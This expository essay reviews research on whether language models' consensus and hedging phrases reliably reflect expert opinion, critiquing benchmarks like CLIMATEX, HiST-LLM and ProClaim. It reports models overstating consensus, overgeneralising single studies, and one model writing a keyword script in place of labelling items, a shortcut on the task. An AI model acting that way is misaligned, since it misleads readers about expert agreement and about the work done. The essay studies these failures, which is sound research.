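The second reply is better, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT had checked anything. "There is no historical record" is an epistemic marker, and a model can learn to attach it to questions about politicians' mishaps. A better test would mix invented mishaps with real but obscure ones. A model that had only learned to imitate denials would deny both.

Fisher's definition also doesn't settle whether a phrase is informative. She doesn't require sources to be reliable, so a model that checked every claim against an unreliable website would not be bullshitting, even if its claims of consensus were worthless. A model with no checking step could still use "historians generally agree" six times as often for settled claims as for disputed ones, which would make the phrase informative.

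Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, thinks replies such as Fisher's don't fully answer the original argument on its own terms. He objects that the original argument has implausible implications, and draws on philosophical theories of what it means for an artefact to have a function. Function matters here because a product can have more than one. Developers may train a model to continue text and then sell it as a way to get answers, and a phrase that is adequate for the first purpose can be inadequate for the second.

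### People learn their hedges too

A biology student learns to write "is well known to" by imitating the papers she reads. The phrase still carries information if she uses it only where her reading supports it. Reviewers help keep it informative by objecting when she misuses it.

Ulmer and colleagues want language models to imitate human hedging more closely, an approach they call "anthropomimetic uncertainty". They expect people to treat chatbots as conversation partners, so they think a chatbot should express uncertainty in a form people already know how to read. They also point out that a word like "probably" suits a vague estimate better than a figure such as 63%, which suggests a precision the model may not have. But of the 53 papers on expressed uncertainty that they collected, 61% used numerical expressions and only 19% considered markers that fit naturally into the answer.

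Ulmer and colleagues don't want models to seem more human than they already do, or to copy everything people do. A model that copied polite or deferential hedges, for example, would give less reliable signals. They want a model to use each expression consistently across conversations, adapt to the person it is addressing, and explain why it is uncertain.

Using phrases consistently can conflict with adapting to the user. If, on the same evidence, a chatbot told a cautious user that a claim was "possible" and a bolder user that it was "likely", its choice of word would partly depend on the user. The chatbot could avoid this by keeping the phrase the same and adapting the explanation around it. Ulmer and colleagues cite some evidence of the problem from a study in which the user's uncertainty influenced the model's.

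### What a speaker takes responsibility for

A hedge affects how accountable a speaker is for a claim, as well as how certain the claim sounds. In an example from Ulmer and colleagues, someone who says "I am sure that the deadline is tomorrow" when it was actually today can expect more criticism than a colleague who said "I think it's tomorrow". In studies they review, confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they were wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged was more resilient.

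A consensus claim divides the responsibility differently. A historian who writes "Historians generally agree that the tariff worsened the Depression" is responsible for describing her colleagues' opinion correctly, but she shares responsibility for the claim about the tariff with them. If later research shows that the tariff did not worsen the Depression, she can fairly reply that she reported what most historians thought at the time.

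This responsibility gives readers a reason to rely on the phrase without checking it. The historian's colleagues will read what she wrote, and misreporting their views would damage her reputation. A chatbot has no such reputation to protect within a conversation. DeVilling points out that its sentences still work as assertions, because they present the claim as something the reader can rely on. The reader therefore gets what looks like an expert's guarantee that no expert has given.

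The company behind a chatbot has a reputation at stake, and it can penalize false assurances during training. But customers rarely discover that a chatbot has misreported what historians think, and training can penalize only the errors that graders notice. Readers therefore have less reason to trust "historians generally agree" from a chatbot than from a historian, and more need for evidence of how the chatbot uses the phrase.

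### Test 1: Does the phrase go with its target?

The most basic test is whether a phrase has a likelihood ratio well above 1. If "historians generally agree" passes, it is informative for the mix of settled and disputed claims tested.

A model can pass this test by copying the conventions of a genre. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model covers 200 claims in two styles. It uses "historians generally agree" for half of the claims in general overviews and 5% of those in specialist articles, regardless of whether historians agree.

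| Style | Settled claims | Settled claims with the phrase | Disputed claims | Disputed claims with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General overview | 80 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Specialist article | 20 | 1 | 60 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 41 | 100 | 23 |

The phrase appears on 41% of settled claims and 23% of disputed ones, a ratio of 1.8. But within each style, it is equally common on both. The phrase indicates only that the text is an overview, and overviews contain more settled claims. A reader who can already see that the text is an overview learns nothing more from the phrase about whether a claim is settled. Chatbots write most of their explanations in something like the overview style, so a difference measured on mixed texts could disappear in ordinary use. The court formulas of the Classical Chinese model showed a similar dependence on form.

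Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing claims within one genre and subject. Counting how often a model uses each phrase is less helpful, because the counts don't show which claims the phrase is attached to. Ulmer and colleagues found that the markers most common in several collections of human text also tended to be the most common in models' answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. This looks like imitation, although they couldn't confirm that the models had trained on those texts. But a careful writer would also use "probably" more often than "presumably".

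### Test 2: Does it follow the evidence or the tone?

A second test varies the evidence and the style separately. Researchers could give a model a file on an invented historical dispute, including a survey in which 90 of 100 specialists accept a claim. They would then change the 90 to 50 and nothing else. If "specialists generally agree" reflects the evidence, the phrase should disappear from the model's answer. It should return when they restore the 90, even if they also rewrite the file in a hesitant tone.

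Passing the test would show that the model's use of the phrase depends on evidence in the prompt, which a genre convention can't explain. The model could still describe expert opinion incorrectly when it must rely on its training alone.

Existing experiments mainly cover the half of this test that concerns tone, and the results are poor. Hedges on subjective questions mostly vanished when a prompt demanded a straight answer. Ulmer and colleagues gave commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. In the neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. When addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both words and numbers.

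To measure whether boosters went with correct answers and hedges with wrong ones, the researchers used Yule's Y, a standard measure of association:

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc)).

Here a and b are the numbers of correct and wrong answers with boosters, and c and d are the same counts for hedges. Y is 1 for perfect use, 0 for no relationship and −1 for perfectly reversed use. If a model gave 30 correct and 10 wrong answers with boosters, and 10 correct and 30 wrong answers with hedges, Y would be 0.5. Y varied greatly between roles, even within the same model. Part of the change could have come from different answers rather than different wording, but either way the reader couldn't rely on a booster to mean the same thing in each conversation.

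### Test 3: Does it keep its meaning in new subjects?

If "historians generally agree" and "biologists generally agree" indicate similar levels of agreement, a reader who has learned to interpret one can interpret the other. This consistency would also make genre copying a less likely explanation, because imitating military history would teach a model little about when to use the phrase for soil fungi. A test of consistency should use subjects that differ in difficulty and style from those on which researchers first measured the phrase.

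Hedges and boosters have been unreliable so far. The accuracy of answers containing them, and the model's internal confidence in those answers, shifted from one set of questions to another. Ulmer and colleagues also found drastic differences between subjects for the same model. But models shouldn't be held to a standard of perfect consistency, since people interpret these words inconsistently too. In one study that Ulmer and colleagues review, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even when the two conditions were equally common. It would be enough for a model's phrases to keep the same order and roughly the same levels of certainty across questions.

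### Test 4: Does it depend on the state it reports?

The most demanding test is a causal one, in which researchers would change the state a phrase is supposed to report, keep everything else the same, and see whether the phrase changes. For "I'm fairly sure", that state is the model's own confidence. Ji and colleagues changed how certain a model sounded by altering its activations, but they didn't show that its confidence normally controls its wording.

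The phrase "historians generally agree" carries information if its use depends on historians' opinions, which reach the model through text. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a small model on nearly identical collections of text. In the first collection, nearly all the historians who discuss an invented treaty would accept the same account of it, and in the second they would be divided. No text in either collection would describe the overall state of opinion. If only the copy trained on the first collection then wrote "historians generally agree" about the treaty, the phrase would depend on what historians had written and not just on the topic or the style of the question.

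A phrase such as "historians generally agree" could still carry information even if a model learned it entirely by imitation. Historians' opinions affect what they write, their writing affects the model's parameters, and the parameters determine when the phrase appears. Imitation removes this connection only if the model learns the phrase without learning when historians use it. Even with the connection in place, the phrase can mislead, because a few prolific historians may have written most of the text on a subject. It would then still reflect historians' opinions but give too much weight to those few.

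## Can models judge how strongly experts support a claim?

A model can use "historians generally agree" reliably only if it can tell strongly supported claims from weakly supported ones. Few fields grade how well supported their claims are, but climate scientists do, as do the curators of some medical, scientific and historical databases. Researchers can test models against those grades. Models answering from memory do better than chance on these tests but still make many mistakes. They do much better when they can search the literature, although in one prominent test the search may have turned up the answers themselves.

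### How the IPCC grades its findings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments. In guidelines issued in 2010, it asks its authors to rate their confidence in a finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high. They base the rating on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how much scientists agree. Stronger evidence and broader agreement both raise the rating.

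Likelihood has its own scale, on which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. A single sentence can use both scales. In its latest assessment, the IPCC says the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is very likely between 2°C and 5°C, with high confidence in the lower figure but only medium confidence in the upper one.

An IPCC confidence level therefore indicates how strongly the evidence supports a claim. It is much more informative than "scientists generally agree" because it distinguishes four or five levels of support instead of one.

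### Restoring the hidden labels

In *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) tested whether models could recover these grades. They found 8,094 complete sentences ending in a label such as "(high confidence)" in the three main volumes of the latest IPCC assessment. They removed the labels from a test set of 300 sentences and asked models to restore them. The prompt identified the statements as coming from the IPCC and offered four levels, leaving out "very low confidence" because it hardly ever appears in the final reports.

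The best model in 2023, GPT-4, restored 44.3% of the labels correctly, and 47.0% when the prompt included one example of each level. Three college-educated volunteers who weren't scientists averaged about 36%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered "high" would have scored 33%. Of the 300 statements, 100 were labeled high confidence and 100 medium.

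To see the direction of the errors, the researchers gave the levels scores from 0 to 3 and averaged the answers.

| Experts' label | Correct score | GPT-4's average, with examples | Volunteers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Medium | 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| High | 2 | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| Very high | 3 | 1.98 | 1.88 |

GPT-4's answers rose with the experts' labels, so it could partly distinguish better-supported claims from weaker ones. It overestimated support for claims with low and medium confidence, which the researchers describe as overconfidence. But it underestimated "very high" by a whole level, and its average across all 300 statements was only 0.1 above the correct one. Its answers bunched in the middle of the scale. Some bunching is unavoidable, because a wrong answer about a "low" or "very high" statement can only err toward the middle.

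The bunching would still matter to someone reading a consensus claim, because it gives weak claims labels that are too high. The reported scores imply that GPT-4 answered "high" 139 times and was right 66 times. It gave that answer for 66% of the statements whose correct label was "high" and 37% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. It answered "low" only six times but was right five times, so a "low" from GPT-4 was a strong signal. The other 45 of the 50 low-confidence statements got a higher label.

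Memory may explain part of the score. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, after the IPCC published the first volume but before it published the other two. For each one-level rise in the experts' label, GPT-3.5's average answer rose by 0.44 of a level on the first volume and by 0.19 on the later ones. This difference would fit with the model having seen the first volume, including its labels, in training. But the first volume also deals with physical science, which may be easier to judge than the subjects of the other two.

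### The 2025 follow-up

The same researchers repeated the test with newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Labels restored correctly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search | 88.3% |
| Small classifier trained on the other 7,794 statements | 53.7% |
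| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, best setting | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| Keyword program written by OpenAI's o3 | 40.7% |
| Three non-experts | 36.2% |
| Always answering "high" | 33.3% |

Without search, models had improved little in two years. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 48.7% is less than two points above GPT-4's best score from 2023, and with 300 statements each figure has a margin of error of nearly six points. Almost every model still overestimated confidence on average, mainly on the low- and medium-confidence statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average was only 0.07 of a level too high, while that of Llama 3 70B, the worst model, was 0.44 too high.

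The small classifier's result is the hardest to reconcile with reading these scores as knowledge of climate science. The classifier has 355 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chatbot, yet it beat all of the large models that worked without search. Its advantage was training on thousands of labelled IPCC sentences, from which it could pick up which topics and phrases tend to go with each label. The keyword program relied on wording alone. Instead of labelling the 300 statements one by one, o3 wrote a short script that gave "high" to sentences containing "very likely", "medium" to those containing "suggest" and "low" to those containing "unlikely". The script contained no information about the climate, but it still scored higher than the three volunteers.

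A large model might use the same cues. If so, its judgement of expert support would depend on how cautiously a sentence is written, and a poorly supported claim in confident prose would easily fool the model.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can limit its length. The researchers varied this limit for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens.

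| Reasoning limit (tokens) | Labels restored correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 64–192 (best result) | 45.0% |
| 768 (worst result) | 35.7% |
| 24,576 | 41.7% |

The answers also became more confident. The model's average confidence was 6% above the correct average with no reasoning and 21.3% above it with 384 tokens of reasoning.

Lacombe and colleagues conclude that more reasoning "consistently impairs" calibration, but their accuracy figures don't support so strong a claim. Accuracy rose, then fell, then returned to where it began, and the initial gain was ten statements out of 300. The drop from 45.0% to 35.7% is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from one model on one set of statements. It is safer to conclude that extra reasoning didn't help. This is plausible, since a model that lacks information about how much evidence supports a claim can't get it by reasoning for longer.

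### Did the search find the answers?

Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 48.7% to 89.3%. The researchers take this to mean that models judge expert confidence well once they have the right evidence. But the test statements are sentences, some lightly edited, from IPCC reports that are available online. A search for one of them could easily return the original page, where the confidence label follows the sentence in brackets. The paper doesn't report which pages the searches returned, so readers can't tell whether the models judged the evidence or copied the label.

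A separate experiment makes copying look more likely. *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?* (Lu, 2025) pairs 612 conclusions from the same IPCC assessment with the paragraphs of evidence that came before them. The models read both, with the confidence level hidden, and chose between low, medium and high.

| Model | With the evidence | With only the conclusion and its source |
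|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 57% |
| o3-mini | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 41% |

About 55% of the conclusions had high confidence, so always answering "high" would score about 55%. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini beat that by around ten points with the evidence and by only two or three points without it. Lu calls the second result substantially above the baseline. That is a generous description of such a small gain, although both models used all three levels and correctly classified a fair share of the conclusions at each one.

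These models were given the IPCC authors' summary of the evidence and still got a third of the answers wrong, with only three levels to choose from. It would be surprising if evidence from a web search got Gemini to 89% with four levels. The models and statements differ, so this isn't proof. Researchers could settle the question by blocking the IPCC's pages and any copies, or by using statements from a report that hasn't come out yet.

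Copying a label is a reasonable way to answer, but only where a body like the IPCC has already done the grading. A careful writer who wants to know how sure climate scientists are will look up what the IPCC says, but no such body grades claims about the causes of the Great Depression.

### Cancer hazards

The 2025 follow-up also used the classifications of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which reviews the evidence on whether chemicals, occupations and other exposures cause cancer. IARC puts each exposure in one of five groups: carcinogenic to humans (1), probably carcinogenic (2A), possibly carcinogenic (2B), not classifiable (3) or probably not carcinogenic (4). The groups reflect the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk, so a weak carcinogen belongs in group 1 if the evidence that it causes cancer is excellent.

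Lacombe and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify 1,053 agents and exposures. It got 66.9% right without reasoning, 62.4% when they introduced reasoning, and 62.2% at the highest reasoning limit. Its overestimate of the evidence grew from 15.6% to 35.6% as the reasoning limit rose to 320 tokens.

The model scored higher here than on the climate statements, but that doesn't necessarily mean it judges cancer research better. The paper gives no score for people or for a program that always names the most common group, so it is hard to say how good 66.9% is. Many websites also reproduce IARC's public list of classifications. A model that has memorised part of the list can put asbestos in group 1 without understanding the studies behind that classification.

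### Attested or inferred?

The Seshat Global History Databank is the closest thing historians have to a graded record like the IPCC's. It covers more than 600 past societies, mostly from 4000 BCE to 1850 CE, and records whether each one had features such as writing, courts or a professional army. Research assistants, supervised by established researchers, code each feature from the scholarly literature, and experts have reviewed about 14,000 of the 36,000 entries used here. An entry is "present" or "absent" if the evidence is direct, and "inferred present" or "inferred absent" if it is only indirect.

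In *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues turned the entries into multiple-choice questions and put them to seven models in August 2024. They measured balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers calculated separately for each possible answer and then averaged, so a model can't raise its score by always choosing the most common answer.

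| Model | Four choices (chance: 25%) | Two choices, present or absent (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40.8% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 39.5% | 62.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 39.0% | 60.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35.6% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.6% | 57.6% |

The two-choice scores show that the models' main problem was that they didn't know the facts. They had some ability to tell attested facts from inferred ones. GPT-4o scored 44.7% with four choices, but it would have scored about 32% if it had been right about presence 63.2% of the time and then guessed at random between attested and inferred. This comparison is rough because the two formats may not cover the same questions.

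Raw accuracy was higher, at about 53% for the two best models on Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page, but a program that always answered "present" would get 47%.

GPT-4-Turbo did worst on recent periods, where one would expect the most writing. Its balanced accuracy was 55.3% for 8000 to 6000 BCE and 38.7% for 1500 CE onwards. By region, it scored 49.2% on Latin America, 44.4% on Europe and 38.0% on Oceania, its lowest. Complexity Science Hub's *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?*, the institute's own account of the study, disputes that the model did worse on recent periods because they have more entries to get wrong. It cites the Basin of Mexico, where the model did better on the earlier years of a period with roughly constant numbers of entries.

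Hauser and colleagues say that the models fell short of experts, but the main results include no score for human experts. Coding a feature as "present" or "inferred present" also takes judgement, and two historians might code it differently. The test covers only one part of evidential support, since historians can disagree about a claim despite direct evidence and can be nearly unanimous about something they have inferred.

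These models are now old, but how their scores varied between tests is still informative. GPT-4-Turbo got 95.8% on the high-school world history questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and 46.0% on Seshat. Hutchinson's *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) compared five history benchmarks and found a similar drop. Models did well on questions that had probably appeared in their training text, on Western history and on multiple-choice formats. They did much worse on new questions, on global history and when they had to write their own answers.

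Hutchinson concludes that models are good at recognising patterns but can't yet reason historically. He submitted the article in November 2025, so his conclusion about reasoning doesn't cover models released since. His point about pattern recognition matters for consensus claims because a model that does well on familiar textbook questions may be poor at judging how strong the evidence is for a less familiar claim.

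### Rebuilding a consensus from the literature

All of these tests except the web search relied on a model's memory or on evidence researchers had chosen for it. Two studies from 2026 had models go through the published literature instead.

In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) chose a subject without a scientific consensus, high-temperature superconductivity. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance. In ordinary ones, such as lead, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. This doesn't explain the materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures, which physicists have argued about since the 1980s.

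The researchers started with 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year, about 17,900. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and physicists refined the groups into nine candidate mechanisms. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini then scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 to 5, guided by about 25 expert-labelled examples. It found some support for at least one mechanism in 5,446 papers.

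The resulting history matches what physicists would expect. Crystal vibrations are the dominant explanation in the early literature. After the discovery of copper-based superconductors in the late 1980s, support splits between several explanations, and the leading one differs from one family of materials to another. A claim that "physicists generally agree that high-temperature superconductivity arises from" any single mechanism would therefore be wrong.

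To check the method, Cheng and colleagues rescored 50 papers with reworded prompts, different temperatures and other OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4. The overall pattern held, though changing the model made the largest difference. This shows that the scores are stable but not that they are right, since there was no agreed answer to compare them with. The researchers say full consensus is hard to reach even among themselves.

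Counting papers also isn't the same as asking physicists. The researchers tried weighting each paper's score by its citations and by how new its methods are:

weighted score = Z × score × citations × average of e^(−0.05 × age of method in years).

Z is a constant that sets the overall scale. A ten-year-old method gets a weight of 0.61, and a 60-year-old one gets 0.05. The weighting raised support for some newer explanations of the copper-based materials. It also shifted support away from crystal vibrations in pure elements such as lead, and the researchers describe this shift as bringing out emerging reinterpretations. But crystal vibrations are the textbook explanation for those elements, so the shift could equally mean that the formula gives too little weight to old, settled work, since researchers write few new papers about questions they consider closed. The result depends partly on whose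 opinions are counted, as it does in surveys of historians and economists.

In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) test systems on ProClaim-eval, their set of 718 claims from five databases that experts maintain. One claim is "TOI-2267 d is a planet orbiting the star TOI-2267 B". The correct answers come from the curators' records, which support 403 of the claims and refute 315. A system can also answer "uncertain".

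The researchers built a program, ProClaim, that searches for papers, extracts the relevant facts and stores each one with its source and a note of whether it supports the claim. A second, smaller model then decides whether there is enough evidence or the program should search again, up to four times. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, matched the experts from memory, after reading five abstracts, and as part of ProClaim.

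| Claims about | From memory | "Uncertain", from memory | With five abstracts | In ProClaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins acting on proteins | 63% | 26% | 66% | 80% |
| Signals between cells | 53% | 25% | 48% | 78% |
| Gene regulation | 21% | 66% | 60% | 72% |
| States of atomic nuclei | 5% | 95% | 13% | 52% |
| Planets around other stars | 7% | 89% | 36% | 66% |

The low scores from memory on the last three sets are partly by design, because the researchers had removed claims that a language model could answer without searching. On the claims about planets, Sonnet answered "uncertain" 89% of the time and was wrong on about 4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "uncertain" 3% of the time and was wrong on about half. Both models lacked the information, but only Sonnet usually indicated this, and the prompt offered "uncertain" as an answer.

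On the two sets about proteins and cell signals, Sonnet matched the experts on 60.3% of claims when it had one abstract chosen by experts, but on 52.2% when it had five from a quick search. It often answered "refute" because the abstracts contained no explicit support. A chatbot that does one quick search and then writes "there is no scientific support for this" could be making the same mistake.

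Storing extracted facts also helped. In a sample of 200 claims, Sonnet reached 77% with the facts, 70% with the full text of the same papers and 65% with their abstracts. But ProClaim had only a modest lead over general-purpose agents. It matched the experts on 73% of all claims, while Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each matched them on 68% when they had the same search tools.

This test uses a minimal definition of "consensus". For the cell signals, a claim counts as supported if the curators added it in 2025 with at least two publications behind it. That is a reasonable standard for a database, but not what most readers would understand by "biologists generally agree". Every claim is also labelled either supported or refuted, and none concerns a question on which specialists are known to be divided, so a system could judge all 718 claims correctly and still claim agreement in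 a field where there is none.

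## Do models report agreement where experts disagree?

In CLIMATEX and HiST-LLM, researchers asked models to grade claims one at a time. A chatbot writing an ordinary explanation has no such instruction, and it can misreport expert opinion in two ways. It can present one side of a dispute as the accepted view (false consensus) or a settled question as open (false balance).

A chatbot can give a false impression of consensus without using a phrase such as "historians generally agree". If it states only one side's version as fact, the reader has no sign that a dispute exists.

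A brief search found no study that directly compares claims of consensus in models' prose with what experts think. The evidence comes from studies of related problems, such as how models summarise conflicting sources.

### Summarising a dispute

In 1462 Vlad the Impaler, the ruler of Wallachia, led a night attack on the camp of the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II near Târgoviște, in what is now Romania. The Romanian and Turkish editions of Wikipedia give conflicting accounts of it. Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026), in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, extracted claims from both articles and used a language model to pair up those that conflicted, such as that the attack was a victory and that it was a failed assassination. They had a model summarise the conflicting claims under four instructions, and a separate copy of a model scored each summary from 0 to 1.

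| Instruction | Neutrality | Preserves the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the dispute and attribute each claim | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the plain instruction, the model tried to resolve the dispute and often chose one side's version, for example on whether the attack succeeded. The researchers call this "hallucinated consensus" and recommend the last instruction to prevent it. But the two middle instructions worked almost as well, though neither mentions preserving a dispute. Only the plain instruction did much worse, and it is the one most users would type.

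The experiment covers a single event, and the paper doesn't report how many summaries the scores represent. The scoring also favours the last instruction. The researchers count a summary as neutral if it describes the conflict and attributes each claim to its own tradition, and that instruction was to do nearly the same thing. The perfect score therefore shows mainly that the model followed the instruction.

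The conflict is also between two encyclopedia articles, and specialists in Romania and Turkey may agree on more than the articles do. If so, the instruction that the researchers recommend would exaggerate the disagreement among historians. They acknowledge the related risk that preserving every conflict produces false balance when one account is pseudohistory.

### Why one-sided sources look unanimous

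The same study shows how a collection of sources can suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. It covers the Battle of Posada, which Wallachia and Hungary fought in 1330. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview sorted 119 citations from three editions of Wikipedia by whose account of the battle they supported. Human annotators checked many of the labels and mostly agreed with them.

| Wikipedia edition | Citations | Pro-Romanian | Pro-Hungarian | Neutral or contested |
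|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 45 | 91.1% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| Hungarian | 52 | 23.1% | 25.0% | 51.9% |
| English | 22 | 31.8% | 0% | 68.2% |

The citation counts are inferred from the total of 119 and the percentages the paper gives for each side. Only two sources appeared in more than one edition. Creanga and colleagues point out that language partly explains the small overlap, since Romanian editors naturally cite historians who write in Romanian.

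They say the sheer number of one-sided citations in the Romanian article creates an "illusion of consensus." But which sources an article cites seems to matter more than how many, because the Hungarian article has slightly more citations and looks balanced.

The Romanian article has 41 citations for the Romanian story and one for the Hungarian. Combining all three editions gives totals of 60 and 14, so 81% of the citations for either story support the Romanian one. But that figure still depends on which books the editors chose to cite. A Romanian editor could raise it to 85% by adding 20 more books from the same tradition, even if no historian had changed their mind.

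A language model that learns from such text, or retrieves it in a search, has the same problem. How often a view appears is evidence of how many experts hold it only if the two are correlated. In technical subjects they often are. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) argues that models usually give mainstream scientific answers because mainstream science dominates what the internet says about technical subjects. But in national history, the dominant view in one language may be a minority view in another.

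*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested AI search products on debate questions that leaned toward one side. It counted an answer as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against. Even in "deep research" modes, which search many pages and write a long report, GPT-5 gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of the questions, YouChat to 63.1% and Microsoft's Copilot to 94.8%.

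Deep research did make the products less likely to combine a one-sided answer with a very confident tone. A reader would get more cautious wording but still not learn what the other side argues. However, the study didn't check whether experts were divided on each question, and a one-sided answer may be right when experts consider the question settled.

### Turning one study into a general fact

A model can also overstate agreement by dropping the words that tie a finding to a single study. For example, it can turn "In this trial, 60% of patients improved on the drug" into "The drug helps patients," which sounds like established medical knowledge. Linguists call the second sentence a generic, which is a claim about a whole category that doesn't specify how many members it covers.

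Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it was a generic, described the results in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows the percentage of summaries of those abstracts that contained one.

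| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for all three models. The experiment doesn't show why, but the request may have led the models to write more assertively.

Models differed widely in how often they overgeneralised. Generalised conclusions were 69 to 73 percentage points more common in Llama 3.3 70B's summaries of the medical abstracts than in the abstracts themselves, while Anthropic's Claude models stayed closest to the originals. The odds of a generalised conclusion were also 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, so some of the overstatement comes from a setting that developers can change.

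The researchers also compared the models' summaries with those written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest of medical research, and report that the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations. That figure is an odds ratio (4.85), which exaggerates the difference in likelihood when an outcome is common. If half of the experts' summaries generalised, it would mean that 83% of the models' summaries did, or 1.7 times as many.

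Peters and Chin-Yee treated the original wording as the standard and didn't assess whether the evidence justified a broader claim. After dozens of consistent trials, "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" may summarise the field better than a past-tense report of any one trial. But when a model is asked to summarise one paper, that paper gives it no basis for describing the whole field.

A follow-up study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), examined how people and models interpret such sentences. The researchers wrote three versions of each of 18 findings from psychology and medicine, one as a generic, one in the past tense and one with a hedge. They collected ratings on five-point scales from 432 people and from 100 separate chats, half with ChatGPT-5 and half with DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows how each group's ratings of generics differed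 from those of laypeople.

| Group | How broadly the finding applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

The researchers who knew these fields were the most cautious, and both models were less cautious than laypeople. However, fifty chats with one model are not equivalent to fifty independent respondents, so the models' averages are weak evidence of how other models would respond.

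The study also covered how best to report a single statistically significant result. Among the people who chose an option, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 6% preferred "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the second version 52% of the time. In one response, its stated reason was that hedges and references to the study can make the message harder for non-experts to interpret. DeepSeek was closer to the human respondents and chose "This study suggests" 56% of the time.

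Without an evidential marker such as "This study suggests", the reader can't distinguish a single result from the settled view of a field.

The models' high ratings may sometimes have been warranted. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related findings or a consensus in the literature. Those justifications were themselves consensus claims, and Peters and colleagues didn't report checking whether they were true.

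### "Many experts say"

A vague attribution such as "many economists say" is harder to prove wrong than "historians generally agree". In Whaples's survey, about half of the economists agreed that the New Deal lengthened and deepened the Depression. A chatbot could write "many economists say the New Deal prolonged the Depression" or "many economists say it didn't", and the survey would support either sentence.

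"Many" requires only a sizeable number of people, so a phrase such as "many historians believe" can be true whether nearly all experts, half of them or a large minority hold the view. A model could use the phrase truthfully every time and still be about as likely to use it for an unsettled claim as for a settled one (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

*Machine Bullshit* comes closest to counting phrases such as "historians generally agree" in political answers. Liang and colleagues gave five models prompts about political opinions and used another model to check the answers for weasel words. The share of answers flagged ranged from 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83% for GPT-4o-mini. On one set of prompts about conspiracy theories, GPT-4o-mini's rate was 91%.

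These percentages overstate how often the models cited unnamed experts. The instructions to the judge listed "experts believe" as a weasel phrase, but also "some", "many", "might" and "could", so a sentence like "Some voters support the policy" could count. Such wording is often appropriate in answers about politics, because experts can't settle whether a country should have higher taxes.

The human check of the labels is another reason for caution, because the volunteers agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.03, where 1 means perfect agreement). The judge model matched the volunteers' majority label 83% of the time, but most answers had the same label, so a judge could have reached a high figure by giving that label almost every time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.21.

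The people in this check judged answers to a different set of prompts, mainly requests for advice about products and services, so the study doesn't show how well people would agree with the judge about political answers. Its results suggest that noncommittal wording is common in political answers, but they don't show how much of that wording makes claims about experts.

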